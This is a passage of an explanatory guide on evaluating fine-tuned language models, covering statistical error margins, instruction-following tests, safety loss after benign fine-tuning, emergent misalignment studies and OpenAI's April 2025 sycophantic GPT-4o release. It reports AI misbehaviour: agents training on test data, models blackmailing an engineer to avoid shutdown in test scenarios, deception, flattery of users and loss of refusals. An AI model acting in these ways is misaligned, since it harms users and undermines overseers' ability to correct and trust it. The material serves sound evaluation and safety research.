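Even if every score is right, another 110 instructions would give a different average. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test items as a random sample of all the items the developer could have used. The standard error of the average is then the standard deviation of the item scores, s, divided by the square root of their number, n. The 95% interval is

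$$\bar{x} \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Raschka's scores run from 0 to 100. If their standard deviation is 40 points, which is plausible for a mixture of good and bad answers, the 95% margin of error for the average of 110 items is 1.96 × 40 / √110, or about ±7.5 points. The average of 50.32 is therefore compatible with a true average from about 43 to 58.

The other prompt template's average of 48.87 lies well inside that range. In *Chapter 7 Exercise solutions*, Raschka also reports an average of 47.73 for a model trained with the instructions masked from the loss, and takes this as a sign that masking makes the model slightly worse, but the averages alone cannot support that.

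#### Comparing item by item

All three models answered the same 110 instructions, so the developer can compare two models more precisely by subtracting one's score from the other's on each instruction. Some instructions are hard for every model, so much of the variation in scores is common to all three, and the subtraction removes this shared variation. The developer then uses the standard deviation of the differences in the same formula.

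If the differences have a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin is ±3.7 points. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated would give ±10.6. With the ±3.7 margin, the interval for the first template's lead of 1.45 points runs from −2.3 to +5.2, and the interval for its lead over the masked model runs from −1.1 to +6.3, so both still include zero. Reducing the margin to 1.45 points would take about 730 items, and even then a real difference of that size would be detected only about half the time.

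The figure of 20 is a fairly optimistic assumption, because it requires a correlation of 0.875 between the two models' item scores. Two fine-tuned copies of the same GPT-2 might reach that, but at a correlation of 0.5 the margin would be ±7.5 again. The real value is easy to calculate from the saved scores.

The formula also assumes the items are independent. If a test set contains ten versions of one exercise, a model that fails the first will probably fail the others, so the ten provide less information than ten unrelated items. In Miller's example from a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for this tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40–60% too small. The correct intervals would then be roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times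 as wide as reported.

#### Asking more than once

When the product samples its answers, chance also affects each item's score. Averaging several answers per item reduces this part of the error. In Miller's worked example, two answers per item cut the variance by a third and six cut it by five ninths, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of items.

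Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows how much these methods can gain together on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two typical models with about 50% accuracy, the smallest difference that would count as statistically significant is:

| Method | Smallest difference |
|---|---|
| Separate averages, one answer per problem | 11 points |
| Problem by problem, one answer each | 8 points |
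| Problem by problem, averaging many answers | 2–4 points |

Lowering the temperature to make the answers more stable is not a substitute, because the test would then measure a model that behaves differently from the one in the product. Miller also gives an example in which lowering the temperature does not improve precision, because the model then gets each item either always right or always wrong.

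### Test items, judge runs and training runs

More test items reduce the error from the choice of items, but they do not remove every source of variation.

Running the judge repeatedly usually matters least. *MARO* (2026) notes that judge verdicts can change between runs even at temperature 0. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public-sector uses, ran one judge ten times and found that a single response's score typically varied by about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. This equals 5 points per item on Raschka's scale, or about half a point in an average over 110 items if the variations are independent.

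In *MÖVE*, scores varied two to four times as much between judges as between runs of one judge. On one measure, Mistral Large 3 gave the same responses an average score of 0.898 and GPT-4o Mini gave them 0.823. Adding more items would not remove this 7.5-point gap. *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes over 94% of the variance in its standard MT-Bench set-up to constant differences between judges. Such a difference cancels out when the same judge scores both candidates, unless the judge treats them differently, as in Fiedler's biology test. This month's score is therefore not comparable with last month's if the judge has changed in between.

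Repeating the fine-tuning gives a different model each time, because the order of the training data and other random choices change. Wang lists training seeds among the sources of noise but gives no figures for repeated fine-tuning. Thomas fine-tuned four GPT-2-sized models twice under the same rule, and the results suggest a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. This is a rough estimate, but variation of that size would add a margin of about ±4 points when a developer compares one run of each recipe.

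This last margin matters when comparing two prompt templates, but not when deciding whether to release a particular saved model, since that depends only on how good that model is. Comparing templates requires training several models with each. Raschka's gap of 1.45 points, from one run per template, is well within the combined margin of about ±5.5.

### Right every time

An average also doesn't show whether a model fails on the same items every time or occasionally on many. Kelly and colleagues built a test to distinguish these cases. It has 136 groups of four closely related questions, 544 in all, and each question is easy for most people. One question is how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers asked each model every question six times.

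If c of the six answers are correct, the chance that four of them drawn at random are all correct is

$$\frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

A model that answers a question correctly in five of six tries has a single-try accuracy of 83% on that question, but only a 33% chance of four correct answers in a row. The strictest measure multiplies these chances across the four related questions, so all 16 answers have to be correct.

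| Model | One try | Four tries at one question | All 16 tries in a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored 96–98% on a single try but averaged 86% on the strictest measure. Repeating the same question accounts for little of that drop, most of which appears only when the model also has to answer the three variants. In most groups where one of the 12 best models made any error, it answered three of the four questions correctly every time.

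Gemini 4 Carbon's errors cluster on particular questions, so a developer can find many of them by rewording test instructions. If the errors were independent, with a 95.6% chance of a right answer on each try, the model would get all 16 right only 49% of the time, and the drop would have been far larger.

These percentages do not describe everyday requests, because the researchers kept only questions that had made at least one of their trial models fail, and more than half involve images. A developer can easily copy the method on a small scale by writing three variants of each of 30 important instructions and running each variant several times with the product's decoding settings. If the product uses greedy decoding, repeating a prompt will add little information, but the variants are still useful. High single-try accuracy may be enough for a person who can spot a bad answer and ask again,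 but a program that acts on every answer needs consistency.

### Tuning against the test set

All these intervals assume that the developer did not use the test set to improve the model. Suppose a developer tries 20 changes that make no difference, and tests each against the current model on the same items. Each has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one looks significantly better would be 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. The same-item optimism that Chang and colleagues measured in checkpoints arises this way, and it applies equally to prompt templates, decoding settings and datasets.

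Developers can make a test set less reliable without noticing. They read the worst answers, add a few similar training examples and run the test again, or they adjust the judge's rubric until the new model's score looks fair. Either way, the score rises partly because the developer has fitted the model or the judge to the 110 test items.

The temptation grows when AI agents do the fine-tuning, since they can try many changes quickly. Peng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VibeTraining-Bench*, cite an earlier benchmark in which such agents trained models on the test data. In their own benchmark, agents can request validation scores as they work, but the test data are on a separate system that the agents cannot access. That system scores each agent's final submission on the test set only once and gives the agent no feedback.

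A human team can follow the same rule by having a colleague hold the test set. If the team changes the model because of a bad result, the test items become validation data, and the team needs new test items for the next release decision.

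## Faults outside the test set and after release

A model can do well on its own task's test set and still be unfit to release, because fine-tuning changes parameters that the model also uses for other tasks. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that when a query had nothing to do with food, Qwen3-8B acknowledged this 99.6% of the time before training on nutrition data and 10.7% of the time afterwards. Even a large test set would miss this change if it contained only questions about food.

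Developers look for such side effects by regression testing. They give the same prompts to the model before and after fine-tuning, with the same decoding settings, and compare the results. Many developers start with a model that already follows instructions and declines dangerous requests, rather than a base model, and they need to know whether it still does both after fine-tuning.

*Industrial-Instruction* (2026) argues that a developer has to measure the damage because the training method alone does not predict it. The paper uses MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions on 57 subjects, before and after training. A multiple-choice score shows whether the model can still pick the right option, but not whether its written answers have changed. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), for example, fine-tuning cut the average length of Qwen3-4B's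 answers to the IFEval prompts from 1,721 characters to 572.

### Instructions that code can check

IFEval is the usual test of whether a model still follows general instructions. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) collected 25 types of instruction that a short program can check, such as writing a minimum number of words, using no commas, answering in all lowercase or ending with an exact phrase. They attached one to three of these to each of 541 requests, removed illogical combinations, varied the wording and edited the requests by hand.

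One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requires an answer of fewer than 487 words. The program checks only the word count, so an answer with the wrong name would pass.

Even a simple check can reject a correct response. If a model must end an email with a set phrase and prints the phrase in bold, the formatting marks stop the text from matching. IFEval therefore has a strict score and a loose one. For the loose score, the program also tries versions of the response without asterisks, without the first line and without the last line, in every combination, and accepts the response if any version passes. This allows for an opening such as "Sure, here it is", but it can also pass a response that exceeds a word limit, because deleting a line may bring it under the limit.

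The score also depends on whether the program counts instructions or whole prompts. A response that meets one of two constraints gets half credit when the program counts instructions and none when it counts prompts. In November 2023, GPT-4 scored 83.6% by instruction and 76.9% by prompt, so a developer comparing two models has to use the same method for both.

Comparing the models prompt by prompt shows whether a drop in score is larger than chance would explain. Suppose the fine-tuned model fails 60 prompts that the starting model passed, and passes 30 that the starting model failed. The score has fallen by 5.5 points, with a 95% margin of error of about ±3.4 points. The 60 new failures are also the responses most worth reading.

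*InstructReplay* (2026) describes a case in which fine-tuning on factual questions weakened instruction following. The researchers fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on 9,600 factual questions and answers from two fields. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the starting models' answers to general instructions averaged about 340. After training, the pass rate on IFEval fell by 11 points for length constraints, but by 55 points or more for constraints that required a structure or particular content. In one example, the starting model wrote a letter in lowercase as instructed, while the fine-tuned model replied with a single sentence that broke the lowercase rule. The researchers hypothesize that the models learned to answer everything tersely, which would also explain why scores on knowledge tests fell much less.

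This kind of damage may be easy to repair, for example by adding longer answers to the training data, but it still matters to customers whose instructions used to work.

### When models train for the test

IFEval has been public since 2023, and many developers now train on similar instructions. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) built IFBench, a successor with 58 new types of constraint and 300 prompts. Under one constraint, the response must contain two statements for every question in it. In mid-2025, models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench.

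Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval's constraints. Their training experiments are better evidence for this than the gap between scores on IFEval and IFBench, their new test, because the gap could partly come from the difficult constraints they deliberately chose for IFBench. Adding more of IFEval's constraint types to the training data raised scores on IFEval but made less difference on IFBench. Models also did worse on IFEval when the numbers in the training constraints came from a different range, for instance limits of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test.

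They also used the code checks as a reward in reinforcement learning for an 8-billion-parameter model called Tülu 3, with these results:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (a judge model compares answers to general requests) | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU | 68.7 | 66.4 |

The model became much better at following constraints, including new ones, but its general answers got worse. Pyatkin and colleagues illustrate this conflict with a request for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice. Models trained this way tend to satisfy the constraint but give a worse recipe. A developer who looked only at IFEval would have concluded that the model had improved.

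The checks also leave out much of what users ask for. *LIFT* (2026) points out that IFBench's constraints apply to the whole response and do not test whether it includes required content. LIFT's own test adds content requirements and constraints on only part of an answer. A developer can add a few dozen similar instructions from the product, such as "put the refund deadline in the first sentence", and keep them out of training.

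### Safety lost through harmless data

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals, even when the training data contain nothing harmful. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models for a single epoch on ordinary instruction data. One of the datasets was Alpaca, whose prompt template Raschka uses. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded the responses from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table shows the share with the worst grade:

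| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

For GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on Alpaca, the count rose from 18 responses to 105. The figures before training differ between datasets because each dataset had its own system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Qi and colleagues used the same system prompt before and after training, so the prompt does not explain the rise.

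Deliberate attacks did far more damage than fine-tuning on Alpaca. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8%. But a well-meaning developer knows to avoid such examples and has no obvious reason to suspect Alpaca.

Mixing refusals into the training data helped only partly. After fine-tuning on Alpaca with 250 to 1,000 refusals added, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses was about 20–22%, still roughly four times its rate before fine-tuning. Requests involving malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst affected, so a short test on one or two other subjects could have missed most of the damage.

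Newer models show the same weakness. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B after fine-tuning on GSM8K math problems. The loss was again smaller than after fine-tuning on harmful data.

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that in all 138 fine-tuned models, a simple classifier reading the model's internal activations could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, even when the model had begun to comply with harmful requests. Because a model can encode that a request is harmful and still comply, a developer has to test how it responds to such requests. It also helps to include harmless requests that sound dangerous, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score on harmful requests alone.

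### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users in these examples had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not mention the flaws. The resulting model gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. For instance, it praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this side effect emergent misalignment.

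Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original study's best-known figure, 20% misaligned answers, came from eight questions chosen afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%, which is a better estimate of how common the behaviour was.

The original study had two control models. One was trained on secure answers to the same requests. The other was trained on the same flawed code, but the users in its training data requested the flaws for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither became broadly misaligned on the standard questions. The second control is more informative because its code was identical to the misaligned model's. It suggests that the misaligned model had learned something about the kind of assistant that would slip flaws into a user's program.

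An ordinary test set could make this worse. If the developer takes test items from the same data, the reference answers also contain security flaws, and the model gets a higher similarity score for reproducing them.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and found it with other kinds of bad data. They trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct advice in the same fields did not have this effect. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers read samples from every model they called misaligned to confirm the label.

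#### How common it is

Schreiber and Goldstein again found that training on insecure code made GPT-4o more misaligned, but they did not find this effect in most open models. They trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, twice each, and had them complete 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both very large, were clearly more misaligned after insecure code in both runs. Three other models were clearly more misaligned in one run.

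The misbehaviour also tended to appear late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, an earlier checkpoint had learned at least 90% of the coding task and showed no statistically significant misalignment. This supports testing several checkpoints for side effects as well as task performance. The earlier checkpoints may still not have been safe, because a small effect can fail to reach significance, and the researchers chose the checkpoints with the same test they used to judge them.

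A misalignment rate of 5% is weak evidence of misalignment without a matching control. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) applied the usual eight questions and judge thresholds to models fine-tuned on harmless statements of taste. The judge marked 5.9% of coherent answers from models trained on aesthetic preferences as misaligned.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built such controls into a larger test. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause the problem. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. Their test, EMERGE, has 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery. It leaves out items from the same field as the training data, and it scores each behaviour by its change from the starting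 model:

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

Here r is the share of responses that show the behaviour. If a model deceived in 50% of cases before training and about 65% after, Δ is 0.31, meaning that the share of cases without deception fell by 31%.

The controls barely changed. Among the models trained on bad data, the average Δ ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Size did not explain the differences, although Schreiber and Goldstein had found the effect mainly in the largest models. The two studies used different data and tests, and each covered only part of the range of sizes, so a developer can't yet assume that a small model is unaffected.

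The usual eight questions ranked overall damage fairly well (correlation 0.84) but missed particular changes. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code gave a rate of zero on those questions, but discrimination rose by 0.18. Training on bad mathematics also gave zero, but deception rose by 0.31. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once and relied on judge models, so the individual figures are less certain than the general pattern.

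#### Faults that depend on the prompt

A model can also behave well on standard questions and badly on the same questions in another form. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, put questions into a form that resembled the training data:

| Model and training data | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers when the prompt resembles the training data |
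|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% good chat answers | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users asked for as teaching material | near zero | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% safe recipes | 0% | 8.7% on one question |

In the first row, the system prompt told the model to format its answer as a piece of Python text. In the last row, the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. The result in the second row changes the original study's conclusion, because the teaching requests had hidden part of the problem in GPT-4.1. GPT-4o showed almost none of this problem, at 0.3%.

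These results also make apparent repairs harder to trust. Wang and colleagues found that 200 good examples fully suppressed the misbehaviour on their test. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) report in *An Emergent Mirage* that such rapid recoveries largely disappear after controlling for answer length. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 good examples and still found occasional misbehaviour when the prompt looked like code.

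Regression tests should include questions unrelated to the fine-tuning task but in the same format as the fine-tuning data. For example, a support model should be tested on questions about medicine or politics, using the company's own template and usual system prompt.

### Training on cases like the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows that training a model on cases similar to a known fault can improve its score without fixing the underlying fault. The paper uses fictional scenarios in which a model acts as an agent with tools and can reach its goal unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. Anthropic discovered such misconduct when it assessed its Claude 4 models during training. The company now attributes it largely to a gap in the safety training for those models, which had consisted mostly of chat without tools.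 Good behaviour in chat did not carry over to agents.

The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests:

| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million | about 3% |
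| A larger set of these | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on scenarios like those in the tests nearly eliminated misbehaviour in the tests, but did not reduce it in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Another model was trained on advice, with examples in which the user faces a dilemma and the model explains what to do and why. This model did best in the audits, although its training data looked much less like the tests.

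A hundred new scenarios of the same design would probably have given the same reassuring result. The training scenarios were not copies of the test scenarios, so the result was not inflated in the way scores are when a developer reuses a test set. Only a test of a different design could show how little the model's behaviour had changed in other situations.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, followed the same pattern. Anthropic had trained it on scenarios of this kind, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic had dropped the scenarios and used broader methods.

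The evidence comes from one company's tests of its own models, and the researchers do not fully understand why some of the methods work. They warn that a score of zero on their current tests does not rule out harmful behaviour in other situations. For a smaller developer, the lesson is to keep at least one test that differs in form from anything in the training data, and not to use it when fixing faults.

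### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the flattery to too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, followed on 2 May and described the checks before the release.

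OpenAI's offline tests of the update, which score responses to stored prompts, had generally looked good. In an A/B test, a small share of users received the new model while others kept the old one, and the results suggested that people liked it. The company's safety tests focused on harm by malicious users. Staff with long experience of the models also talked to the new version, a step they call "vibe checks".

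Some of these testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which was not an explicit part of their testing. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in its release process measured it. The company released the update despite the testers' concerns because users in the trial had responded well, and it later called this the wrong decision.

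The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

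The A/B test missed the problem partly because it relied on evidence similar to that used in training. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The test also measured these ratings, along with users' preferences and usage patterns, so a model that had learned to please people in the moment was likely to do well. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that each looked beneficial alone had combined to cause the problem. If so, testing each change separately could not have caught it.

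OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to give interactive testing more weight, add tests for sycophancy and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. The two accounts were written too early to show whether OpenAI kept these promises.

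#### What one case can establish

The episode shows that a model can have a serious fault despite good offline scores and a favourable user trial. It also shows which measurement was missing and that some people had noticed something relevant. The company wrote both accounts, but they are fairly credible on these points because they reflect badly on it.

Published accounts of faulty releases are not enough to estimate how often pre-release checks fail. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, but explained in detail only the one that went wrong. Testers may have felt that other updates were slightly off too, with no bad consequences. To find out how much weight such warnings deserve, a developer would have to record every tester's verdict before each release and compare it with what happened afterwards, even when the release went well.

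The testers' description, "slightly off", wasn't precise enough for anyone to count the fault, so the case doesn't show that impressions are better than measurements. A more useful response would have been to delay the release for a few days, read responses until someone could name the problem, and then measure it in both versions.

### Releasing in stages and writing new tests

No set of tests covers everything users will do, so developers can limit the harm from missed faults by releasing a model in stages, first to staff, then to volunteers, then to a small share of ordinary users. Before each stage, the developer decides what would stop the release and keeps the previous version ready to restore. OpenAI needed about a day to restore a previous version. A developer who publishes a model's parameters for download cannot withdraw them, because other people keep their copies, and so needs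 stronger evidence before release.

A trial reveals a fault only if somebody looks for it. If a fault affects one conversation in 1,000, a trial with 10,000 conversations will contain about ten cases. Someone who reads 100 of the conversations at random has less than a 10% chance of seeing one. Complaints, low ratings and automatic searches help find faults that annoy people. They work badly for finding flattery, which people tend to reward, so the developer also needs to read a random sample of conversations that seemed to go well.

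The developer can turn each confirmed fault into a test item after removing personal details from the conversation and getting any permission needed to use it. The developer writes down what a good response must do, then runs the prompt on both the new model and its predecessor to see whether the fault is new. Most faults need more than one prompt to test. To test for sycophancy, for example, the developer could submit the same weak business plan twice, once as the user's own idea and once as a stranger's. If the model judges the plan much more kindly when it is the user's, it is flattering the user.

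The developer can use some of these items to guide the repair but should keep others for the next release decision. Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that the reserved items should differ from the training examples in form as well as wording. If the training examples concern business plans, the reserved items might involve a medical worry, a quarrel with a friend, or a long conversation in which the user gradually becomes more certain of a mistake.

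Items from real use are also biased toward the people who already use the product and the faults that somebody noticed. When a company opens its model to a new country or connects it to new tools, its old conversations contain few examples of the new use, so the company has to write new prompts and start again with a small trial.
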